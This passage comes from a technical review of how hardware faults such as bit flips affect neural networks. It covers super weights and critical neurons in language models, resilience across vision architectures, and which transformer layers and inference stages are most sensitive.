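| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" an 81.4% probability of coming next. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

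Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list. All of them are in the down-projection, the matrix that returns the output of a layer's feed-forward part to the model's normal width. A super weight multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one, which the residual connections carry through the remaining layers regardless of the prompt. Restoring this activation after removing the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

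*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on five models with known super weights. Perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

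Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. The test can't establish that, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that a super weight need not be the largest weight. The five models may have super weights that weren't among the two zeroed.

*SBFA* (2025) tested bit flips instead of removals. In Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models, one chosen flip lowered accuracy below random guessing on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. This happened both with weights stored in BF16 and with weights stored as 8-bit integers. The corrupted weight stayed within the normal range of its layer, so a check that looks only for abnormally large weights would miss it.

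### Small sets of neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for critical neurons in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each one reacted to noise in the input, then set them to zero one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons, mostly in the down-projections of the outer layers.

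| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the abstract mentions it in connection with the 72-billion-parameter model. Three of the largest models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, still scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests on which guessing would earn some points. Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is also one of the 21 models. Removing 11 neurons raised its perplexity from 12 to 401, so it does have a small critical set.

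The collapse usually required removing the whole set of critical neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing all four raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million, but removing any three raised it to at most 25, and removing any one raised it to at most 18.5. A fault that silenced only one of these neurons would hardly affect the model.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a similar collapse when what it calls keystone neurons are removed. Removing neurons at random from Llama-3.1-8B had the same effect only when the share removed approached 10%. Whole blocks of a network can also be critical. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing a handful of experts sharply reduced output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning.

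### From worst cases to ordinary hardware faults

Removing a weight is a poor model of a bit flip. For a weight of 0.8 in BF16, four of the 16 possible flips divide it by 256 or more, which practically removes it, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10^38. Removal experiments identify weights for which the shrinking flips are dangerous, but flipping the highest exponent bit may be dangerous in ordinary weights as well. If that flip were harmful in even 1% of Llama-7B's weights, the model would have 70 million such harmful bits, compared with a few in the super weight.

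Removing a neuron is even less like a typical fault. It eliminates the neuron's output for every token, whereas a flipped weight bit changes one of the thousands of weights that feed the neuron, and a transient computation fault may corrupt its output for a single token.

Rare critical sites also can't account for the average failure rate of language models. Chai and colleagues injected random faults into the instructions a GPU executes and found that 21.7% of runs with one fault were abnormal, counting crashes as well as changed output. With eight faults, 85.6% of runs were abnormal. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, we would expect 85.9%, so the increase can be explained without special combinations of faults.

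Random faults do sometimes hit a critical bit. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped each weight bit of OPT-125M, a small language model stored in 8-bit integers, with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The model collapsed, with perplexity above 100, in 26 of 500 trials. Each trial contained many flips, but in some of the collapses the researchers identified a single bit that was enough to cause catastrophic damage. If every collapse had such a cause, about 175 of the roughly 680 million weight bits in the model's main layers would be critical, and about one random flip in four million would be catastrophic.

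Large fleets of machines perform so many operations that they can eventually hit even rare sites, but how long this takes depends on how rare the sites are. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study of language-model training that covers 35 million GPU hours. If, for illustration, one flipped weight bit escaped error correction in every 1,000 GPU hours, there would be 35,000 flips in that time. At a rate of one catastrophic flip in four million, the chance of even one catastrophic hit would be about 1%, and a fleet would need over 100 times as many hours to expect one. At the 1.32% rate for VGG16 in 32-bit floating point, about 460 of the 35,000 flips would be harmful.

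The reply is therefore correct for a large enough fleet, but a larger fleet also has proportionally more ordinary harmful faults. Rare sites would cause most of the total harm only if each hit did far more damage than an ordinary fault. A hit might do that much damage, because a corrupted weight affects every request until the machine reloads it. But a model with a perplexity in the thousands produces gibberish, which an operator is likely to notice sooner than a fluent answer with one wrong number.

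## How resilience varies across vision architectures and tasks

Comparisons of network designs are most useful within a single experiment, where every network receives the same kind of fault. Even these comparisons are hard to interpret, because two published networks rarely differ in only one way.

### Six classifiers with 8-bit activations

The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues includes one such series from *PyTorchFI*, a paper by Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues that introduces a fault injector of the same name. Mahmoud and colleagues took six ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit integer activations and flipped one bit of one randomly chosen neuron in each run. They used only images that the network classified correctly without a fault and counted the runs in which the top class changed.

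| Network | Layers | Weights (approx.) | Faults that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 144 million | 0.15% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 26 million | 0.25% |
| GoogleNet | 22 | 7 million | 0.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 18 | 1.2 million | 0.35% |
| ShuffleNet | 50 | 2 million | 0.7% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 61 million | 0.8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain this ordering. The researchers made more than 107 million injections, an average of about 18 million per network, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of only about 0.005 percentage points. The paper reports error bars of under 0.2%, which would be too wide to separate the first four networks if they were in percentage points, but the sample size implies much narrower ones.

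Failure rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with network size in the table. The shallowest network had the highest failure rate, but ShuffleNet's was almost as high with 50 layers, and VGG19 had a lower rate than ResNet50 with fewer than half as many layers. AlexNet has more than twice as many weights as ResNet50 and three times its failure rate. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are the two most compact networks, but their failure rates differ by a factor of two. The effect of width can't be isolated because no two of the six networks differ only in the number of neurons per layer.

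A network with a lower rate of wrong answers per fault can still give more wrong answers per image if it computes more activations, since each one can be hit by a fault. VGG19 computes about 15 million activations in its convolutional layers, and AlexNet computes about 485,000. If every activation were equally likely to be hit, VGG19 would have about 31 times as many faults per image as AlexNet and nearly six times as many wrong answers.

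### Thirty classifiers with 32-bit activations

*Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network* (Rahman, Laskar and Li) tested 30 classifiers in 32-bit floating point. Twelve were trained on ImageNet, thirteen on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and five on German traffic signs. The researchers injected 3,000 single-bit flips into each network, using images it had classified correctly. The table gives the share of flips that changed the answer in some of these networks.

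| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| VGG19 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| ResNet50 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| ResNet101 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 2.3% | 1.2% | – |
| Xception | 2.0% | 2.2% | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6% | – | – |

On ImageNet, VGG19 and ResNet50 ranked in the opposite order from the 8-bit series. MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, was the most resilient of the twelve networks. On CIFAR-100, VGG19 again did better than ResNet50, and on traffic signs the difference between them was well within the sampling error (about 0.4 points for a rate of 1.5%).

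The number format and the choice of fault sites may each account for some of the reversal. PyTorchFI injects faults only into the outputs of convolutions, and a neuron chosen at random from all those in VGG19 is in the first two layers about 43% of the time. Rahman and colleagues picked a layer first and then a value within it, so each of the 25 layers they count in VGG19 received about 4% of the faults. Nearly a third of the faults went to pooling and fully connected layers, which hold few of the network's values. The researchers found that both kinds of layer were more prone to dangerous errors than most convolutional layers.

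Comparing networks within the same family better isolates the effect of depth. On CIFAR-100, the share of harmful faults fell steadily from 1.4% in VGG11 to 0.8% in VGG19. It showed no trend in the ResNets, at 1.4% with 18 layers, 0.8% with 34, 1.4% with 50, 0.8% with 101 and 1.4% with 152. Depth may make VGG networks more resilient, but the total decline is not much larger than the sampling error.

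### Normalisation, residual connections and activation functions

The evidence that normalisation protects against faults depends on the type of normalisation. Local response normalisation seems to protect the early layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, though the comparison with NiN, which doesn't use it, doesn't isolate its effect because NiN also lacks fully connected layers. Batch normalisation did not stop the huge values in Hong and colleagues' study, which is to be expected because after training it scales each value by fixed constants, whether or not the value is faulty.

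The only evidence on how residual connections affect resilience is an indirect comparison between ResNets and VGG networks. On ImageNet, the ResNets had about half the failure rate of the VGG networks, but on CIFAR-100 their ranges of failure rates overlapped. The standard ResNets also use batch normalisation and have a single fully connected layer, whereas the original VGG networks have no batch normalisation and three fully connected layers, so it is unclear which difference matters. A proper test would train the same network with and without residual connections.

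Hong and colleagues ran such a test on activation functions and found that replacing ReLU with PReLU roughly doubled the share of vulnerable parameters. Of the proposed causes, the activation function has the clearest support, at least for faults in 32-bit floating-point weights.

### Pruning, quantisation and training

A pruned network has fewer weights to spare, so it might tolerate fewer faults. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this on a digit recogniser with three convolutional layers. They first trained it adversarially, adding deliberately distorted pictures to the training data so that small changes to an input would be less likely to fool it. They then deleted between 20% and 80% of the weights, smallest first, and retrained it. To simulate permanent faults, they set a growing share of the remaining weights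 to zero at random. The table gives the accuracy on undistorted pictures, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation where it was large.

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty | 80% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% (± 31.1) | 11.8% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% (± 13.8) | 12.2% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% (± 1.4) | 12.8% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% (± 7.0) | 11.4% |
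| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% (± 17.0) | 12.5% |

Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not noticeably increase sensitivity to faults. They acknowledge that the apparent advantage of moderate pruning is uncertain, because the results at 40% faults depended heavily on which weights failed. Their conclusion also depends on counting faults as a share of the weights left after pruning. At the 40% rate, the unpruned network loses 40 of every 100 original weights, while the most heavily pruned one loses 8. This comparison is fair if every stored weight is equally likely to fail, but it doesn't show that a pruned network can lose as many weights as an unpruned one.

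Adversarial training made the network less tolerant of faults. Its accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of an ordinarily trained network, and the gap became clear at fault rates above 20%. The PyTorchFI paper reports the opposite effect in a version of AlexNet for small images. A form of adversarial training that limits how much a disturbance of the input can change the output made the first two layers up to four times less vulnerable, but lowered accuracy by about 3%.

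The two results are compatible because the faults differ. A wrong activation in an early layer resembles a disturbed input, which this training prepares a network to handle, whereas losing 40% of the weights changes the function the network computes. Setting weights to zero never produces a huge value, so we can't infer from the digit experiment how pruned networks respond to exponent flips.

Researchers can also train networks with faults present. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a ResNet18 while replacing the value of one random neuron per layer with a random number between −1 and 1. In later tests, 7,701 of 24 million injected errors changed the network's answer, compared with 10,543 for a ResNet18 with ordinary training. Accuracy was slightly lower with fault training, at 95.34% compared with 95.50%. These results come from one network of each kind.

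The evidence that quantisation improves resilience is more consistent than the evidence for pruning. Storing LeNet-5 as 8-bit integers removed all the vulnerable parameters that Hong and colleagues had found in it. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) reviews other studies that reached similar conclusions, one of which attributes the benefit to the smaller range of values. The paper also cites a study in which networks tolerated more errors after pruning and quantisation, but notes that the study included too few experiments for precise results. The benefit applies to the 8-bit values but not to the 32-bit accumulators.

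### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in a series of blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention part, in which every patch receives information from all the others, and a feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. The attention part uses softmax to turn scores into weights between 0 and 1. The feed-forward part uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

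In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four vision transformers with ResNet18 and ResNet50, all using 8-bit integers. They flipped random bits in the results of multiplications and additions, and measured accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images as the error rate rose from 1 to 10,000 flips per 100 billion bits. ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at about 30 flips per 100 billion bits, and the transformers Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24 at about 90. Accuracy also fell more gradually in the transformers than in the ResNets, where it dropped quickly to zero.

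The threefold difference probably understates the transformers' tolerance. Swin-T does about 2.5 times as many multiplications per image as ResNet18, so the same error rate produces about 2.5 times as many flips. Swin-T's accuracy therefore begins to fall at roughly seven times as many flips per image as ResNet18's. However, several flips occur per image at these rates, so the experiment does not measure how likely a single fault is to change the answer.

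Xue and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the network regained when they protected only one part. The feed-forward parts were the most vulnerable, partly because they do about two-thirds of the multiplications in a standard transformer such as ViT-B. The attention parts were much less vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to softmax, whose output can't exceed 1. Softmax and GELU account for only a fraction of the operations, but faults inside them still reduced accuracy, and by more than faults in the ResNets' simpler non-linear functions did.

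Vulnerability varied less across layers in the transformers than in the ResNets, and it was fairly even across patches. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because attention combines information from the whole image and the blocks all do similar amounts of work. Protecting only a few layers or image regions is less useful when vulnerability is evenly distributed.

Layer normalisation may also contribute, although Xue and colleagues did not test it separately. Unlike batch normalisation, it divides each patch's values by their current standard deviation, so a huge error also increases the divisor. With 768 values per patch, as in ViT-B, a single huge value becomes at most about 28 before a learned scaling factor is applied. The other 767 values shrink almost to zero, so the patch loses its information but can't overwhelm the rest of the image.

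### Steering angles

A steering network has no margin to absorb an error, so its SDC probability depends on how large a change in the angle counts as harmful. If four faults shift the angle by 1°, 8°, 25° and 90°, three are harmful under a 5° limit but only one is under a 30° limit.

The networks in the BinFI study can be compared with one another because all of them used 32-bit fixed point and received faults in neuron outputs. In the figures that Li and colleagues quote from the study, the two driving networks (0.12% and 0.092%) were about as resilient as the best classifier, VGG11 on traffic signs (0.1%).

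The retrospective does not give the limit in degrees, and a different limit would change the two driving figures but not the others. An error just over the limit also counts the same as one of 200°. For a car, the mean or largest deviation may matter more than the number of deviations, and so may the time until the next camera frame replaces a wrong angle.

### Object detection

An object detector has more ways to fail, because it has to find every object, label it and draw a box around it. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared a detector, Tiny YOLO, with LeNet, a digit classifier. In both they fixed one bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight at 0 or 1, with between 7,000 and 9,700 faults per layer. For LeNet, a fault was unsafe if it changed the top class or moved its confidence by more than 5%. For Tiny YOLO, it was unsafe if it met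 any of three conditions:

- The number of detected objects changed.
- The number stayed the same but the labels changed.
- The box around the top-ranked object moved by more than 5%.

This definition counts a missed object and a false detection equally. If the top-ranked object is a car, a fault could move the box around a pedestrian a long way without counting as unsafe.

In LeNet, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. Li and colleagues found the reverse in AlexNet for transient faults. Ruospo and colleagues explain the LeNet result by noting that an early fault damages all later processing. The reuse of convolutional weights across the image probably contributes too. In Tiny YOLO, only the first layer stood out. In both networks, all the unsafe faults were in exponent bits.

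The choice of image mattered more for the detector. In a crowded scene of several horses, faults in the first layer were unsafe about 10% more often, and once the network detected a single sheep instead of the horses. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that complex images are more vulnerable, but they tested only seven images. Their thousands of injections give precise estimates for those images but little evidence about others.

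The difficulty of the picture seems to matter less for classifiers. Rahman and colleagues also injected faults on pictures that the networks misclassified even without faults, where the margin between the top scores is usually smaller. In all 30 networks, the share of masked faults was within one percentage point of the share for correctly classified pictures. This makes sense if most harmful faults are large enough to overcome any normal margin.

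Mahmoud and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv3 on a street scene, where it correctly found a car and a truck. After they set one neuron in every layer to a random 32-bit value, it reported many objects that weren't there, with seemingly arbitrary labels. This example doesn't show how often detectors fail this way, because a single particle strike would not corrupt a value in each of YOLOv3's 75 convolutional layers.

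### Semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. Measuring damage by the share of pixels whose class changes can hide the worst errors. If a pedestrian covers 50 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, a fault that erases the pedestrian changes only 0.5% of the pixels. A fault that shifts the edge of the road by a pixel or two might change more and do no harm. Scoring each class separately distinguishes the two faults, because erasing the pedestrian reduces the pedestrian score to zero.

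The task also affects how much of the output a fault changes. In a segmentation network, a faulty activation in the last layer usually affects the class of one pixel, whereas in a classifier it can change the predicted class of the whole image. A weight in the last layer of a segmentation network contributes to the score of one class at every pixel, so a large error in that weight can make the class cover the whole image or disappear from it.

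Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that very few fault studies deal with segmentation. One study they review, on DeepLabV3+, separates critical faults from tolerable ones. Another found that purely random or badly planned fault injection failed to reveal the sensitive parameters of U-Net. Their own study covers encoder-decoder networks, which condense an image and then restore it to full size. They flip single bits in the stored parameters, layer by layer and bit by bit, in 32-bit floating-point and 8-bit versions, and compare the networks before and after pruning.

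### Counting only dangerous mistakes

Even in classification, some errors matter more than others. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would probably still brake if it mistook a bus for a cab, but might not if it mistook the bus for an albatross. They propose counting only safety-critical misclassifications.

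Their 2024 follow-up with Li, the study of 30 classifiers, sorts the ImageNet classes into ten groups. Six matter to a driver, including people, large animals, two-wheelers and four-wheelers. The other four contain things such as household objects and small animals. A mistake is critical if the original answer is in one of the six driving groups and the new answer is in any other group. Changing "truck" to "bird" is critical, but changing "truck" to "jeep" is not, because both are four-wheelers. Mistakes are never critical when the original answer is in one of the four non-driving groups.

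Without faults, fewer than 10% of the ImageNet networks' mistakes were critical. When a fault changed the answer, the change was critical 26% of the time on average, about four times the share without faults. On CIFAR-100, the average was 37%, about 2.3 times the share without faults. With two other ways of grouping the ImageNet classes, the critical share was also higher overall for changes caused by faults than for mistakes made without them.

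The likely reason is that a network without faults usually confuses similar things, while a large hardware error produces an answer unrelated to the picture. About 30% of the sampled ImageNet pictures belonged to the driving groups. If faults replaced the answer with a random class, nearly every change on those pictures would be critical and no change on the others would be, so just under 30% of all changes would be critical. The measured average of 26% is close to that.

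The shares for individual networks range from 10% to 38%, but chance alone could produce much of that range, because only 19 to 103 of the 3,000 faults injected into each network changed its answer. The range therefore doesn't show that some designs fail more safely than others.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that hardware faults affect safety more than a network's own inaccuracy does. Their results support this only for the severity of each mistake. ResNet50 misclassifies about 25% of ImageNet pictures without any fault, and if about 7% of those mistakes are critical, it makes critical mistakes on 1.8% of all pictures. A fault changes its answer 1.7% of the time, and 26% of those changes are critical, so a fault causes a critical mistake about 0.4% of the time. Even if a fault occurred during every classification, the network's own critical mistakes would be about four times as common.

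The metric also doesn't account for the danger of overreaction. If a fault turns a flower into a boy, the car may brake for no reason. Rahman and colleagues count this as harmless because the car is overcautious, but it might be dangerous on a motorway with another vehicle close behind. False objects in detection carry the same risk, so a metric for driving would have to include the traffic as well as the correct and faulty labels.

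## Language models: which layers and stages are sensitive

A language model runs once for every token it generates and keeps intermediate results from one run to the next, so the harm from a transient fault depends on when it occurs as well as where. In an image classifier, which runs once per picture, such a fault can change only one answer.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model first looks up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token of the prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, about 30 in a medium-sized model. As in a vision transformer, each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part takes normalised copies of the vectors as input and adds its results to the originals through a residual connection.

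Attention begins with the Q, K and V projections, which turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. It ends with the O projection, whose output is added to the vector. The feed-forward part begins with the gate and up projections, which together expand the vector (from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 in Phi), and ends with the down-projection, which returns the vector to its usual length. After the last block, a final normalisation and an output layer, the lm_head, give every token in the vocabulary a score.

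In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt and stores each token's keys and values in the KV cache. It uses the vector at the last position of the prompt to generate the first token of the answer. In the decode stage, the model processes one new token at a time and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. An error in one token's vector can therefore reach other positions only through attention or by changing the token that the model generates.

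### Prompt, first token and later tokens

*Not All Errors Are Equal* presents LLMFI, a fault injector that can target a chosen stage. The paper tests Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, which have 3.8, 6.9 and 8.5 billion parameters, in 16-bit floating point. Nine of the 13 tasks were multiple-choice, and the other four required written solutions to maths or programming problems. Each run had one random bit flip, as either a computation fault or a memory fault, and there were ten runs per question and setting. The models always chose the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gave the same answer unless a fault changed it.

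The table gives accuracy on four tasks, averaged over the three models. ARC consists of science questions, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions, GSM8K of arithmetic word problems and HumanEval of programming problems. The first figure in each pair is for computation faults and the second for memory faults.

| Task | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.31% | 75.73 / 74.93% | 73.41 / 75.82% | 76.22 / 76.31% |
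| BoolQ | 83.71% | 82.81 / 82.05% | 79.47 / 83.12% | 83.71 / 83.71% |
| GSM8K | 61.22% | 60.39 / 59.29% | 59.97 / 59.02% | 60.47 / 60.23% |
| HumanEval | 42.43% | 40.18 / 38.23% | 38.48 / 37.43% | 41.99 / 41.85% |

The paper reports that accuracy, averaged over the three models, fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks (BoolQ) and 5.01 points on written ones (HumanEval). Relative to the fault-free accuracy, these losses are about 5% and 12%. The largest losses for a single model were 4.65 points (Phi on BoolQ) and 5.31 points (Gemma on HumanEval).

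On XCOPA, a test that includes languages such as Haitian Creole, the models did little better than guessing, and faults lowered average accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The researchers warn that a task the model already does poorly is a weak test of its resilience.

In the multiple-choice tasks, the first token decides the answer, so a later fault has almost no effect. A computation fault at the first token lowered the ARC score by 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for one in prefill. This is probably because every fault in the first-token stage strikes the vector that produces the answer, while most prefill faults strike another token's vector and can affect the answer only through attention.

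However, prefill receives more faults because it takes far more computation, roughly 1,000 times as much for a 1,000-token prompt as for a single token. If faults struck in proportion to computation, prefill would cause about 200 times as much total loss on ARC as the first-token stage (1,000 × 0.58 ÷ 2.90 = 200).

A weight corrupted by a memory fault at the first token of a multiple-choice answer can affect only one token that matters, and memory faults did less harm there than in prefill. In the four written tasks, the weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer, and memory faults did more harm on average than computation faults at every stage. Persistence doesn't fully explain the harm, because in all four tasks a memory fault at the first token lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points more than one in prefill, even though the prefill fault would last longer.

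Faults at later tokens look mild partly because the researchers chose a decoding step at random, up to a limit of 512 tokens on HumanEval, and a short program may already be complete by that step. When they chose the step themselves, between 2 and 64, earlier faults did more harm. They also injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one GSM8K solution. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a later calculation.

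Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, also found prefill more sensitive than decoding. They flipped bits in LLaMA-2-7B at a set rate instead of once per run. At one flip per million bits, the model solved 2.6% of GSM8K problems with errors in prefill and 13.2%, close to its normal level, with errors in decoding. They explain that errors in prefill corrupt the cache that every later token reads. At a fixed error rate, however, the stage that does more computation also receives more errors, so the comparison doesn't show that each prefill error does more harm.

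### Early and late blocks

*Not All Errors Are Equal* compared blocks by injecting computation faults at the first token, with the projection, site and bit position held fixed. Accuracy generally fell only when the faults were in the last three or four blocks. On ARC, for example, Phi's accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% for faults in any of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% for faults in the last three.

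The researchers conclude that transformer blocks have a self-correcting effect, and that faults near the output occur too late to benefit from it. The effect is modest in Phi, whose fault-free accuracy on ARC is 85.20%. A fault in an early block lowered that accuracy by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 points for a fault in one of the last three blocks. Most of the damage from an early fault therefore remained after all the later blocks.

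Xie and colleagues found the opposite order, with earlier blocks somewhat more vulnerable. A difference in method could explain this, because they corrupted many values during prefill. At that stage, an error in an early block alters the keys and values that all later blocks store. In the last block, an error after the attention part matters only if it strikes the final position of the prompt, because the model never uses that block's outputs at other positions.

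A third study found no consistent relation between a block's depth and its sensitivity. Chai and colleagues injected 5,000 faults into each of six small models and traced each fault to a block. In Llama3.2-3B, the error rate was close to 30% for the first block and much lower in the middle and later ones. GPT2-large had peaks in its first three blocks and in several later ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, most blocks were below 5%, with a peak at block 24. With fewer than 200 faults per block in a 28-block model, the smaller peaks may be noise, but the first-block rate of nearly 30% can't be. So the last blocks are not always the most sensitive.

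### Why the down-projection is sensitive

Differences within a block were larger than differences between blocks. On BoolQ, faults in the down-projection of the last block reduced accuracy as follows:

| Model | No fault | Fault in last down-projection | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 76.78% | 7.22 |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 72.13% | 10.00 |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 74.58% | 10.43 |

The gate and up projections were the most resilient, while the Q, K and V projections and the normalisation layers had intermediate resilience. *Not All Errors Are Equal* attributes this to changes in vector dimension: expanding a vector spreads an error over more numbers and dilutes it, while reducing the vector's dimension concentrates the error.

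This explanation doesn't fit the way the faults entered the model. LLMFI injects a computation fault into a projection's output. A flip in the down-projection's output occurs after the reduction, so the reduction can't have concentrated it. Flips in the output of the gate and up projections do pass through the reduction, but they did the least harm.

A simpler explanation is that errors in the gate and up values can shrink before they reach the token's vector, while errors in the down-projection's output are added to it at full size. The model multiplies each gate value by an up value, so an error in one shrinks if the other is close to zero. The product is then multiplied by the down-projection's weights, many of which are small.

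The experiment also covered only the last block, where little computation remains to mask an error. Repeating it in an early block would show how much of the loss comes from being close to the output. Injecting errors of equal size before and after the same projection would test the role of dimension more directly.

### How one huge value distorts a normalised vector

Xie and colleagues found the same weak point but attributed it to normalisation. They ran OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B with 8-bit inputs and flipped bits in the 32-bit sums. The O projection and the last projection of the feed-forward part were much more sensitive than the others. In both models, these are the only projections whose results go into a normalisation.

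LayerNorm, which vision transformers also use, subtracts the mean μ of a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation σ:

new value = (*x* − μ) / σ

RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalization, divides a vector by its root mean square. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) stays the same because its root mean square is 1. If a fault turns the first number into 100, the root mean square rises to about 50, and the vector becomes roughly (2, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02). The faulty number is no longer very large, but the three correct ones are now close to zero.

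In a vector of *n* numbers, an error *d* in one of them raises the variance σ² by about *d*²/*n*. For *n* = 3,072, an error of 55σ shrinks the correct numbers to about 71% of their normal size, and an error of 550σ shrinks them to 10%. In an example that Xie and colleagues plot, a single error raised σ from 2.83 to 6.30, which shrinks the correct numbers by more than half.

The residual connection makes this worse, because it carries the original vector, including the huge number, past the normalisation to the next block. Every later block and the output layer then receive a distorted copy. By contrast, softmax limits the effect of an error in a query–key score.

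The difference may also come from the number format. In Xie and colleagues' setup, the output of the K projection is converted back to 8-bit integers, which limits the size of any error, while the output of the O projection stays in floating point. They observed that errors in the high bits of K stop getting worse beyond a certain size. Because the projections that feed a normalisation also lack this limit, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of normalisation from the effect of number format.

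Normalisation seemed to protect AlexNet and CaffeNet in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which is compatible with the finding for language models. In both cases, normalisation shrinks the huge faulty value along with the correct values in its group. In AlexNet, the group is a few neighbouring activations out of hundreds of thousands, so the network loses little. In a language model, the group is the whole vector for one token, which is all that the model carries forward at that position. The other tokens may make up for the loss if the affected token is one of many in a long prompt, but they probably can't if it is the token that produces the answer.

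Chai and colleagues found normalisation to be the least vulnerable component in their six models. When a fault inside a normalisation layer altered its output, the model's output was wrong in generally less than 2% of cases, compared with about 3% to 6% for the attention and feed-forward parts. These figures do not cover huge values that arrive at a normalisation layer from elsewhere.

### A few large errors or many small ones

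Xie and colleagues also tested whether one large error does more harm than many small ones with the same total. They injected identical errors into OPT-1.3B and varied their number while holding the total constant. For example, a total of 2^24 could be one error of about 16.8 million or 1,024 errors of 16,384.

In the O projection, the model kept acceptable accuracy only when the total consisted of many small errors. The variance formula predicts this. If *k* equal errors add up to a total *S*, each is *S*/*k*, and together they raise the variance by about

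*k* × (*S*/*k*)² / *n* = *S*² / (*k* × *n*)

Dividing the same total among 1,024 errors therefore reduces the added variance by a factor of 1,024.

In the K projection, by contrast, a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely reduced accuracy, while a few large errors or many small ones did little harm. The limit on 8-bit outputs would explain this pattern. Above the limit, making an error larger does no further harm, so dividing one huge error into several that still exceed the limit increases the damage. Once the errors become small enough, the damage falls again.

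This is an exception to the rule that larger errors do more harm. Experiments that flip a single bit per run can't reveal it, because a component that tolerates any one error may still fail from the number of errors at a high bit error rate.

### The output layer and the embeddings

Chai and colleagues found that the lm_head was the most vulnerable component in all six models. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the faults that altered the lm_head's output made the model's output wrong. An error there changes a token's score directly, with no later layer to mask it.

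Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a different order of sensitivity in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. They flipped bits in the weights of three DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on competition maths problems. Accuracy fell first with errors in the attention or feed-forward weights, then with errors in the lm_head. The embeddings, the table that supplies each token's starting vector, were the most robust.

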